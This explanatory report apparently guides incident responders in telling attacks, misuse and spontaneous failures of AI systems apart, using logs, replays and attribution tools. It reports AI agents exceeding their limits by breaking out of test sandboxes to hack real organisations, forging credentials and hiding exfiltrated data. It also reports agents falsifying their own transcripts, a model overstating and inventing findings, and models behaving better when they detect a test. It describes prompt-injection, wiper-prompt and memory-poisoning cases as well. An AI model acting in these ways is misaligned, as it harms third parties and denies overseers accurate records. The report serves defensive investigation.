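The figure is not a general rate, because the transcripts came from highly capable models in a hacking test, and OpenAI had selected them because the agents were connected with the incident. An office assistant that answers questions about holidays is unlikely to tamper with its logs. Still, the finding shows that a responder can no longer assume an agent's transcript is a reliable record just because no human intruder had access to it.

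Innocent gaps in the transcripts were more common than falsification. Most of them lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the software environment had reset during the run. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the sequence. It checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI could retrieve exact times.

Operators should therefore keep logs where the AI system cannot change them. NIST recommends sending log data continuously to a small number of separate servers. If the system is an agent, its credentials should not allow it to edit or delete the logs on those servers. The component that writes the logs should also run outside the environment the agent controls, because otherwise the agent could falsify entries before they reach the servers.

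Responders can then compare records that different systems produced. If an email appears in the transcript but not in the mail server's log, or the reverse, at least one of the records is wrong or incomplete. METR made a similar comparison when it took 100 random messages that agents had left for each other and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From the matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. A team with a few hours can check only the few actions that caused the harm, confirming each one in a log that neither the agent nor the suspected user could have written.

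## Signs that someone is, or is not, behind the behaviour

Once the team has checked its records, it can search them for signs that a person is behind the behaviour. It can examine the accounts involved, the material the system read, the timing and spread of the behaviour, the purpose it served, and the history of changes to the system. Each kind of evidence can mislead. For example, an intruder with a stolen password looks like a customer, and a bug that keeps affecting the same customer can look like deliberate targeting.

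### Accounts and access

An attack often begins with unauthorized access. The logs may show a login from an unfamiliar place, a key used for something new, or an administrator account that nobody on the staff created. In misuse, the login is usually valid but the usage looks wrong. One customer, or several accounts that behave alike, may send far more requests than their stated business would explain. In a spontaneous failure, the accounts tend to look normal, and unconnected people run into the same problem.

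Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a large misuse case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, so the first suspicious account would have revealed only part of the case. At its peak the group's software sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, did 80 to 90% of the tactical work without human help.

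A rate like that proves automation but is weak evidence of intent. A company testing its own network could produce it, as could a customer whose script is stuck in a loop. The human approvals are better evidence. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude extracted data for two to six hours before a person took five to twenty minutes to approve what to steal. Someone was making a decision each time the operation became more serious. An honest security tester might also require approvals, but could produce the client's permission.

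Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without publishing its evidence. Triage did not depend on the attribution, because the responders could close the accounts and warn the victims without knowing who employed the people behind the accounts.

### The content of the inputs

An attack typically uses text that is addressed to the model and placed where the user is unlikely to look. The Coalition for Secure AI summarises demonstrations in which researchers hid instructions in the appendix or metadata of an academic paper to bias an AI-written review in its favour, and planted web text that led a model to promote a fictional product in answers to unrelated questions. In a third demonstration, the instruction was in the configuration of a custom agent, which then kept recommending one brand of shoes.

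Misuse can be obvious from the requests, but experienced users disguise it. The espionage group told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also split each operation into small technical tasks, so a responder who opened a single session would have seen a routine security job. To uncover the operation, the responder needs to read the sessions from all the related accounts together. They also need to check the cover story outside the conversation, for example by finding out whether the firm exists and whether the organisation being tested agreed to the test.

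In a spontaneous failure, the inputs contain no request for the harmful act. This can be hard to establish, because the owner of a web page may have removed a planted instruction since the agent read it. Finding a hostile instruction in the context does not prove that it caused the harm either, because agents that read email and web pages will come across some that they ignore.

### Timing and spread

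The effects of a planted instruction appear wherever a system reads the material that contains it, whoever the user is. Misuse is tied to particular users and usually stops, at least for a while, when the operator closes their accounts. A fault is tied to a particular software version, group of servers or feature, and often starts soon after a release.

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted that the company was responding to accusations as well as bug reports. In its public incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company denied that it ever intentionally degraded quality because of demand. It later identified three overlapping bugs, which Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes:

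- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first. After a routine change in how the company balanced load on 29 August, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
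- A software update in late August exposed a compiler fault that sometimes discarded the most probable next piece of text.

The routing error could easily have seemed aimed at particular users, because someone whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. One programmer could get poor answers for a whole session while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The other bugs produced different symptoms at different rates, and Anthropic called the result "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause" (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

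Comparing platforms is a quick way to narrow down the cause. At its worst, the routing error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. When the same model behaves well on one platform and badly on another, the cause is more likely to be the hardware and software that serve it than its training.

The postmortem is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in denying that it had cut quality to save money. However, the dated changes fit the pattern of complaints. The evidence is weakest for the compiler fault in Sonnet 4, where engineers could not reproduce it and rolled back the change as a precaution.

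Timing can also make misuse look like a spontaneous failure. If a jailbreak spreads on a popular forum, hundreds of unrelated customers may get the same forbidden output within a day, and the operator may blame its latest release.

### The history of changes

The clearest sign of tampering is a change that nobody responsible for the system can explain. In July 2025, such a change reached users of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant installed as a code editor extension. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reported in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that an access token in the software's build configuration had overly broad permissions. An adversary used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

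SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) relays the account of someone who took responsibility. This person reportedly submitted a change on 13 July and then added a "wiper" prompt injection, intended to delete data, which went out in the official release on 17 July. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch. AWS found that a syntax error prevented the malicious code from running.

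The code failed, so the assistant did not misbehave, and a team waiting for strange output would have found nothing. Outside security researchers raised the alarm. AWS wrote in its first bulletin, on 23 July, that someone had attempted a "potentially unapproved code modification". Two days later the company confirmed that a threat actor was responsible and that customers had received the code. The first bulletin was suitably cautious about intent, but it described the modification as an attempt when the code had already shipped.

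In a spontaneous failure, the system's change history usually contains an authorised change whose author can explain what it was for. Misuse often requires no change, since the system is working as its makers intended. But a named author is weak evidence that a change was legitimate, because an attacker with stolen credentials makes changes under the employee's name. Conversely, an engineer's emergency fix, made without a ticket or review, can look like sabotage.

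Large operators also change their systems so often that almost any incident will follow some release. When complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August, Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. In the case of the compiler fault, a workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a related bug had been hiding the deeper problem. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the fault. Responders should therefore ask what a change removed as well as what it added.

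A deliberate change can still cause an unintended failure. In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had deteriorated, and VentureBeat reported on a user who cited logs and patterns of tool use as evidence. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. From 26 March, a bug in a cost-saving feature kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, staff added an instruction to keep answers short, and the quality of the code fell. Users who suspected that a decision had caused their worse results were partly right, but this was still a spontaneous failure because the staff did not intend the harm.

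### Whose goal the behaviour serves

Responders can also ask who would benefit from the behaviour. Misuse usually benefits the customer at the expense of third parties, as it did in the espionage case. The espionage group chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, and there are signs that the group later passed its access to other teams. An attack harms the operator or its users, as it would have harmed Amazon's customers if the planted instruction had worked.

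A spontaneous failure may benefit nobody. Stray Thai characters in an English answer, for example, probably help no one. An agent's harmful behaviour, however, may help it complete the task it was given. OpenAI found that its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to solve the exercises in a cybersecurity test.

A long stretch of activity is the best basis for judging the goal. During the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work. A responder who read only those parts of the log might have mistaken the attack for a malfunction.

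Motives are easy to imagine, so a possible benefit shows intent only if other evidence connects it with someone's action. A company that serves a model could save money by making the answers worse, which made the accusation against Anthropic plausible. An adversary may also prefer damage that looks random.

| Evidence | Attack | Misuse | Spontaneous failure | What can imitate these signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
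| Accounts and access | An unfamiliar login, a key used in a new way, or an unexplained administrator | Valid accounts, often several that behave alike, with usage that does not fit their stated business | Ordinary accounts with no connection to each other | A thief in a customer's account, an authorised security test, a looping script, or an agent that has found a key |
| Inputs | Instructions to the model inside a document, web page or setting | Harmful requests, a cover story, or a harmful job divided into innocent-looking tasks | Nothing that asks for the harm | Ordinary prose that the model takes as a command, or planted text that had no effect or has since disappeared |
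| Timing and spread | Follows the planted material, or starts after a break-in | Follows particular users and may wait for their decisions | Follows a version, server or feature, often after a release | A bug that keeps hitting the same customer, or a jailbreak that spreads on a forum |
| Change history | A change that nobody responsible can explain | Usually no relevant change | An authorised change with a known purpose | A malicious change under a stolen name, an undocumented emergency fix, or a release that happened at the same time by chance |
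| Goal | Harms the operator or its users, often to an outsider's benefit | Serves the user at the expense of third parties | Serves nobody, or serves the assigned task | A fault that happens to save someone money, or sabotage that looks random |

A mixed cause often leaves signs in more than one column, so the team should write down every match instead of stopping at the first.

### Break-ins without a human intruder

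Security teams have traditionally treated stolen credentials, persistence (access kept for later use) and disguised traffic as strong evidence of a human intruder. Events in 2026 weakened that inference. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials, secured lasting access and relayed traffic through ordinary public services, though nobody had told them to attack the company. The UK AI Security Institute's agent had also sent data out through an anonymity network.

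OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that Claude had reached the open internet and compromised three real organisations. One model uploaded malware, which 15 systems downloaded and ran. Another scanned roughly 9,000 targets, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Anthropic described the cause as a failure of containment. In September, it disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access, covered in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). In October, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported that agents under test had meddled with government sites.

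Those agents were taking hacking tests, so their methods are less surprising than they would be in an office. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the security company Irregular, describes behaviour that is more troubling for an ordinary business. In a simulated corporate network, agents with routine jobs forged credentials and hid outgoing data from the network's filters without being told to. One had only been asked to retrieve a document.

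Stolen credentials and hidden traffic still show that someone or something has compromised a system, and they justify the same urgent containment as before, but they no longer show that a person chose the target. To the victim, the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion would have looked much alike, with software using valid credentials to move through the network faster than a person could. The agent's operator can tell them apart because it has the agent's instructions. In the espionage campaign, people had entered each target and approved the escalation, while in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents had received an exercise to solve. A victim that suspects an AI agent should therefore try to identify the agent's operator early and ask what the agent's task was.

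How much to discount these signs depends on what the system can do. A support chatbot that can only answer questions cannot log in anywhere, so if a stolen key is used during an incident involving one, a person is still the most likely explanation. A capable agent with a command line and internet access could have used the key on its own.

### When to suspect poisoning

Responders can seldom confirm in the first hours that someone has poisoned a model's training data. They would have to find the corrupted records, then show that these caused the behaviour and that somebody corrupted them on purpose. The operator often has no copy of the data, because another company trained the model. Even if it has one, someone may have added the corrupted records months earlier, and the relevant access logs may be gone.

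Statistical checks do not show whether an anomaly is deliberate. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends monitoring drift in a model's inputs and outputs as a possible indicator of poisoning, but acknowledges that drift can also come from changes in the environment. For example, a shop's model will drift when customers start buying winter coats. The Coalition's sample procedure for training data looks for unusual distributions or labels and has a person review the results. If such a check wrongly flagged one record in a thousand, the reviewer of a million-record dataset would face about 1,000 false alarms, each of which could be a typing error or a faulty import.

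A clean test result does not rule out poisoning either. An adversary can corrupt a model so that it misbehaves only when a particular word or subject appears, and ordinary evaluations may never include that trigger. The framework describes the same problem in an agent's memory. In one research attack, a user with no special access gets an agent to store misleading reasoning that later affects its answers to other users about a particular patient or product. Standard evaluations miss the stored entry unless they cover that subject, and the access logs contain only ordinary conversations.

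Poisoned memories and retrieved documents are nevertheless easier to investigate than poisoned training data. There may be a single entry to find, with a date and the session that produced it. If the team finds nothing there, several observations should raise its suspicion about the training data:

- The harmful output appears only with one phrase, name or subject, and similar inputs work normally.
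- It consistently favours the same product, person or cause.
- It began after a data update or retraining, when nobody had changed the code or the system prompt.
- Many of the unusual records came from one contributor or arrived within a short period.

All of these can have innocent causes, but they justify preserving the dataset, pausing any retraining and recording poisoning as a possibility. Some systems learn from users' inputs, so another round of training could add more corrupted material or make the original records harder to trace.

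### Playbooks that assume an attack

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework contains six sample playbooks that software or staff can follow step by step. They cover stolen cloud credentials, poisoned training data, prompt injection, tampering with an agent's memory, manipulated tags on retrieved items, and hidden triggers in memory or retrieved records.

Four of those five playbooks depend on a yes-or-no question about detection, such as whether a memory entry is suspicious. If the answer is yes, the team quarantines the material, alerts specialists, and cleans up or filters what it found. Otherwise, the workflow ends. The training-data playbook has no branches and ends after a person reviews the anomaly scores.

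These workflows suit a team that already has good reason to believe it is under attack. When that is in doubt, either answer can lead to the wrong response. Suppose an agent misreads an invoice and saves the wrong bank account number to its memory. If the responder answers yes because the entry looks unusual, the workflow has analysts examine the "suspected attacker query chain" and ends with someone deleting the entry and logging a memory injection, though nobody injected anything. If the responder answers no, payments keep going to the wrong account and no step passes the problem to an engineer.

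The framework's general guidance is broader than its playbooks. It tells staff to check whether strange behaviour is a security incident at all, and its list of incident types includes an agent that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks". Several of the criteria in the playbooks are also useful when the cause is unknown:

- **The route of entry.** The prompt injection playbook distinguishes user input, web content and the agent's configuration. This tells the responder whether to look for a user, an outside author or someone with administrative access, even if the instruction turns out to be innocent.
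- **A snapshot of memory with its trace logs.** These can show which session created an entry and what the agent had read beforehand.
- **Comparison with earlier harmless reasoning.** It helps locate the step at which the agent's behaviour changed, though a difference is not in itself a sign of malice.
- **The retrieved documents.** If the affected sessions all used the same document and the unaffected ones did not, the document deserves attention whoever wrote it.
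- **Model and configuration versions.** They can expose an unauthorised replacement as well as a faulty update.

The playbooks also include a scan for known adversarial templates. A match is useful evidence, though a tester may have put the text there. Finding no match means little because an adversary can write something new. Response times and token counts (a measure of how much text the model has processed) are even weaker evidence because a flood of hostile requests and an overloaded server can produce the same readings.

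An operator could adapt the playbooks to ask whether an entry explains the behaviour and who or what wrote it, instead of whether the entry is suspicious. If the answers are "no" and "cannot tell", the operator should send the case, with the same evidence, to the engineers who maintain the model.

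## Replaying the incident to test the explanations

The logs may record that an agent read a hostile web page before it leaked a file, but the team cannot tell from them whether the agent would have leaked the file anyway. The team can test this by replaying the incident with and without the page.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can identify the cause of an agent's failure by reading a finished transcript, because a transcript does not distinguish the cause from events that merely accompanied it. They say anyone who blames part of the agent's history should test that explanation by restoring the agent to that point, changing only that part, and letting the agent continue.

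### The procedure

If the team saved the right records in the first hours, a replay has five steps:

1. Restore the recorded state in an isolated environment. The agent may repeat the harm, so the team swaps working passwords for dummies and has the tools return recorded responses instead of contacting real services.
2. Run the system with nothing changed, to see whether the behaviour comes back and how often.
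3. Remove or change one suspected cause and leave everything else alone.
4. Repeat both versions many times, because a model's output depends partly on chance.
5. Compare how often the behaviour appears in each version.

Teams in a hurry are likely to skip the unchanged runs, which can make the result misleading. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well AI models could diagnose 62 failed agent runs in a simulated back office of an online shop. They restored each run to the moment before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with the one the diagnosing model proposed, and let the agent continue five times. As a control, they also replayed the agent's original action five times from the same point. When they restarted the runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agents completed the task 27.7% of the time, although all of the runs had originally failed. Without the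 control, a team would attribute that recovery to whatever it had changed.

It is usually better to restart shortly before the harmful decision than at the beginning. *Beyond Skill Evolution*, a 2026 paper on how agents manage their context, points out that rerunning a whole task uses a lot of resources and is hard to interpret, since the later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. But the restart has to come before the suspected cause had any effect. Suppose a planted page led an agent to create a mail-forwarding rule at step 12, and the rule leaked a message at step 30. If the team restarts at step 29 with the page deleted from the agent's history, the rule is still there and the leak still happens.

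Deleting a long document also shortens the input, which can change the output by itself. Replacing it with a harmless document of the same length, in the same position, makes a fairer comparison. The replay should also preserve the apparent source of each text. If the suspect instruction arrived in a tool's output, pasting it into the user's message tests a different explanation. In experiments that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, changing only the apparent source of a wrong claim shifted the rate at which models corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

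### Which change tests which explanation

| Suspected cause | What to change | What it means if the behaviour becomes rarer | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Replace the outside text with harmless text | The text contributed, whatever its author intended | A copy of the instruction in memory or another document |
| Fault from training or a release | Run the previous model version on the same inputs | Something in the release contributed | A fault that exists only on the live servers, which the test servers do not share |
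| Configuration error | Restore the old system prompt or settings | The edit contributed | Other changes that depended on the new prompt |
| Provocation by the user | Replace the user's messages with a neutral request for the same task | The wording contributed, though the user may not have meant any harm | A neutral version that asks for an easier task |

For Grok's remarks about South Africa, the obvious test would have been to restore the old system prompt. Other incidents are harder to test. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Restoring the previous version would have implicated the update, but undoing one change at a time might have shown nothing. Testing causes together needs a different design, which a later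 section covers.

When replaying suspected misuse, the team should limit what the model generates, because each successful replay of a request for malware produces more malware. The team can stop each run once the model has clearly begun to comply, and count that run as compliance.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose an AI office assistant emailed a customer list to an outside address, and the team suspects that a supplier's document the assistant had read caused it to do so. When the team replays the incident, the assistant sends the list in 9 of 20 runs with the document and in 1 of 20 with a harmless substitute.

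If the document made no difference, the ten failures would be scattered among the 40 runs by chance. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly. The probability of exactly nine failures with the document and one without it is

C(20,9) × C(20,1) / C(40,10) ≈ 0.0040,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Adding the more extreme split of ten and none, and then the same two splits in the opposite direction, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.008. Chance would produce such a result about once in 120 attempts, so the document very probably contributed.

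The one failure without the document shows that the assistant can send the list without having read the document. The team should read that run closely. The assistant may have found the same instruction in its memory or in another file, in which case there is more planted material to remove. Or it may sometimes misjudge who should receive the list, and the document makes that mistake more likely. Either way, deleting the document will not end the incident. At a true rate of 5%, an assistant that handles 1,000 such requests a day would still leak the list about 50 times a day.

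Even 0 failures in 20 runs would not have cleared the assistant. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − *r*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 14%. The team could therefore say only, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 14%. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* applies the same reasoning in a 2026 study of data-extraction agents, where zero false alarms in 21 cases still allowed a true rate of up to about 13%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

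Fewer replays are enough if the behaviour is nearly certain. Five failures out of five with the document and none out of five without it also give a *p* of about 0.008, but three out of five against none gives about 0.17, which is weak evidence. Testing more documents requires a stricter threshold. A team that tries ten and accepts any *p* below 0.05 has a substantial chance of blaming a document that played no part. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.005, which the 9-of-20 result would just miss, so the team would need to run a fresh set of replays on that one document before relying on the result.

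### Finding the text to remove

An agent may have read hundreds of passages before it did any harm, too many to test one by one. Several research groups have built tools that narrow down which passages to test.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) identifies the passages that most influenced a language model's output. It uses attention weights, the numbers inside the model that govern how strongly each part of the input influences the output, and averages the highest weights in each passage over many random subsets of the input. An earlier method, *TracLLM* (2025), removes passages and measures how the output changes. It took roughly 6 to 11 minutes per case on long documents that AttnTrace handled in under one minute. AttnTrace needs access to attention weights, so for closed models the researchers used a small open model as a stand-in, which worked well. Across 12 models, planted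 instructions succeeded in 38% to 86% of cases, and in at most 3% after the researchers removed the five passages that the tool identified.

That removal is a small replay, and it supplies the causal evidence. The ranking alone can't, because the tool ranks passages by influence and would return five even if nobody had planted anything. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) makes removal part of the search. It masks the suspected characters, runs the model again, and repeats with the next suspected text until the bad answer stops.

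Agents pose a harder problem because one instruction can set off several actions, with legitimate work in between. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the harmful action and follows the agent's recorded reasoning backwards through every step that departs from the user's request. It reports an injection only if those steps lead back to outside content, because otherwise the agent may simply have misunderstood the request. General-purpose agents asked to find the source directly from the same kind of logs were right about 70% of the time, compared with 94% for AgentTracer.

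The rule is sensible for triage, but the evaluation doesn't measure what matters most for triage, which is how often the tool would wrongly trace a spontaneous failure to a harmless web page. Yao and colleagues traced only successful injections. They also ran the tool on 100 logs with no injection and found that it flagged 3.5% of legitimate steps as departures, but they did not trace those logs back to a source. The risk is real, because the same 100 logs contained 25 steps where the agent had strayed from the request with no one interfering.

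*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an investigator ask a specific question, such as where the agent got a particular booking number or which policy led it to cancel. A responder could use it to ask where an unfamiliar bank account came from. The system chose the right source slightly more often than the best commercial model tested (64.5% against 60.4%). Liu and colleagues caution that it finds evidence in the visible history and does not establish what caused the action inside the model.

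Even after a team traces poisoned material to a source such as the company's document store, it still has to find where the software let it in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) works through a case in which a research assistant produced a false report on one topic. The model might have made the facts up, or someone might have manipulated the web pages or poisoned the document store. In this example, the analyst could rule out the first two explanations from the logs, but 1,518 places in the code could still have admitted the bad content, and checking them by hand would have taken hours. The researchers' tool, Origin, cut the code an analyst had to examine by 64% to 94%. It works only on applications whose code fixes the order of steps in advance, so it does not cover agents that decide for themselves what to do next.

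### Finding the agent and the step

When several agents share a task, the team also wants to know which one went wrong and at what point. One quick method is to ask a language model to work this out from the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When, and tested three versions of the method, in which the model sees the whole log, sees it one step at a time, or repeatedly chooses the half that contains the mistake. In the results that Liu and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4o with the whole log named the right agent in just over half the cases. It named the right step in 14% of the cases from automatically built agent teams, where random guessing scored 19%, and in 4% of those from hand-built teams, where guessing also scored 4%.

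Models have improved since, but long runs are still difficult. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,140 failed runs for *LongRCA Bench*. The original mistake typically came 48 steps before the end, and their method found the exact step in about a quarter of the runs.

Higher scores reported elsewhere may overstate how well a method finds the step that caused a failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. In their own collection of 596 customer-service failures, replay could confirm a decisive wrong step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up while the task was still possible, so there was no single decisive action to find.

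Many benchmarks also consist of errors that researchers planted. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. Planting errors gives reliable labels, but the errors may be unlike natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that processed each turn in isolation were equally accurate on 163 failures, at about 50%. The classifier did better on the planted errors and GPT-4.1 on the natural ones. A tool chosen for its score on planted errors could therefore be a poor choice for diagnosing a spontaneous failure.

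Researchers also disagree about what the "failure step" is. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Canale and Soulis accept any step where changing one action rescues the task, and the 13 models they tested often found such a step. Finding the failure step under either definition doesn't identify an adversary. If an agent reads a planted instruction at step 5 and sends money at step 40, blocking the payment prevents the loss, but the evidence of who was behind it is at step 5.

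| Method | Test material | Accuracy | Cost | Use within hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Long documents with planted instructions | 96–99% of the named passages were planted, and the tool found 78–85% of all planted ones | 19–44 seconds per output on data-centre hardware | Yes, to choose what to remove in a replay |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,041 questions about agents' actions | Right source in 64.5% | About 7 seconds per question on one processor | Yes, as a source of leads |
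| Yao and colleagues | 600 successful injections among 9,000 harmless tool calls | Right entry point in 94% | Needs the agent's reasoning records | Yes, once other evidence points to injection |
| Cai and colleagues | 8 attacks on 5 applications | Right entry point in all 8 | Needs the source code and some labels from its developers | Only if the developers prepared it beforehand |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,140 failed runs | Right step in 24%, right role in 51% | Needs no training | Only to suggest which role to examine first |
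| Canale and Soulis | 62 repeatable failures | The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 points | About 1,100 to 41,700 reasoning tokens per diagnosis, plus the replays | Yes, if the team can restore the state |

These results all come from research rather than live incidents. A sensible approach is to use a fast tool to pick two or three suspects, then spend the available hours replaying those. With enough machines, the team can run replays in parallel, so 40 need not take much longer than one.

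### When the replay is not a faithful copy

A restored system may differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a test environment that had no language model and in which tools failed at random, restored them, and compared what followed with the original run. The snapshots' hashes matched, yet the restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it made every copy match the original. Even without it, the restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, so a team that compared replays only with each other would have missed the problem.

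Hosted models can respond differently to identical requests, and the operator cannot prevent this. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a model on another company's servers, none of the four comparable responses matched the original, whereas all 34 matched on servers they controlled. A team can account for this variation by comparing rates, but it cannot compensate for a provider having replaced the model since the incident. If the unchanged replays never show the behaviour, the update may have removed it. The team should ask the developer for the exact version, and Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access for investigators in serious cases. If the team has to use a different version, alternating the changed and unchanged runs at least ensures that a further update partway through affects both equally.

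Outside services make replay difficult even when the team has recorded all their responses, because the agent may make a new request. In the hosted-model test, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had already diverged from the original run, so there was no recorded response to return. A simulated service can supply one, but its responses then become part of the experiment. Ending each replay at the agent's first harmful or harmless decision, before the runs diverge, is often cleaner.

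In the isolated environment, dummy passwords, an empty inbox or a clock three days slow may also lead a capable model to treat the replay as a test and behave better than it did with real customers. If the model treats every replay as a test, the behaviour becomes less frequent with both the original document and the substitute, and a real cause looks harmless. If only the substitute looks artificial, the behaviour may disappear for that reason and the team will wrongly blame the original. Realistic replacement data reduces the risk. The team should also search the reasoning traces for remarks about being tested, though a model can treat a replay as a test without mentioning it there.

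Some behaviour is too rare to reproduce reliably by replay. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs has a 98% chance of not appearing in 20 replays, and a team would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The problem is worse with better agents. Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeatable failures from a stronger agent and got only three from 210 first attempts. On replay, the agent completed those three tasks 60% to 80% of the time.

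A failed reproduction does not show that an adversary was present, because a changed model, a missing web page, an incomplete snapshot or bad luck would give the same result. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the compiler fault in Sonnet 4, although no one had attacked them. A successful reproduction does not rule out an adversary either, because a model poisoned during training will misbehave in a clean environment whenever the trigger is among the recorded inputs, just as a model with an accidental fault would.

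## Weighing the evidence and making a provisional call

Several hours into an incident, a team may have a hostile instruction in a document, a replay that partly supports the instruction as the cause, and similar errors in sessions that never involved the document. Each finding fits more than one explanation. The team can combine them using Bayes' rule, starting from the base rate of each cause (how common it is among incidents of this kind) and adjusting it for how likely each finding would be under each explanation.

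Without a base rate, a team will read too much into a suspicious sign. Suppose that 1 incident in 100 is an attack, and that an unfamiliar login appears in 80% of attacks and 5% of other incidents. Among 10,000 incidents, 80 attacks and 495 other incidents would involve an unfamiliar login, so an incident with such a login would have only a 14% chance of being an attack.

### What incident databases record about intent

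Public databases are the obvious source of base rates. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause and type of harm. The initiative reports that about half were intentional. The AI Incident Database publishes its own copy of these labels for 988 incidents, of which 416 (42%) are intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 neither. This copy is probably older, which may explain its lower figure, since the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

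The intentional share covers more than attacks. A harm is labelled intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, so a company that deliberately built a biased system would count, even with no adversary involved. Even the malicious cases are mostly misuse. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents with malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Only 76 of the 988 incidents in the other copy come under privacy and security, the heading that covers attacks on AI systems but also accidental leaks.

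The OECD's monitor of AI incidents is larger but less useful for this purpose. Language models select its entries from news coverage, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of all incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists harm, severity, industry and affected groups among the information the monitor holds, but not intent. The reporting form it proposes has a field for how the AI system was related to the incident, but one of the options, "overreliance and intentional misuse", combines careless use with deliberate misuse.

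Two catalogues from 2026 cover only AI agents and similar systems, so they are closer to what many responders face. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) found no attacker in 62 of 72 agent incidents that caused real-world harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) collected 487 records, made up of 92 failures with no adversary, 110 attacks or attempts in the wild, and 285 disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. The share of failures with no adversary in the registry rises from 19% to 46% if the last group is excluded.

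| Source | Incidents counted | Unintentional, or no adversary |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 988 incidents of all kinds | 57% |
| Wang and colleagues | 72 agent incidents with real-world harm | 86% |
| Kumar and colleagues | All 487 records | 19% |
| Kumar and colleagues | The 184 records with real harm | 47% |

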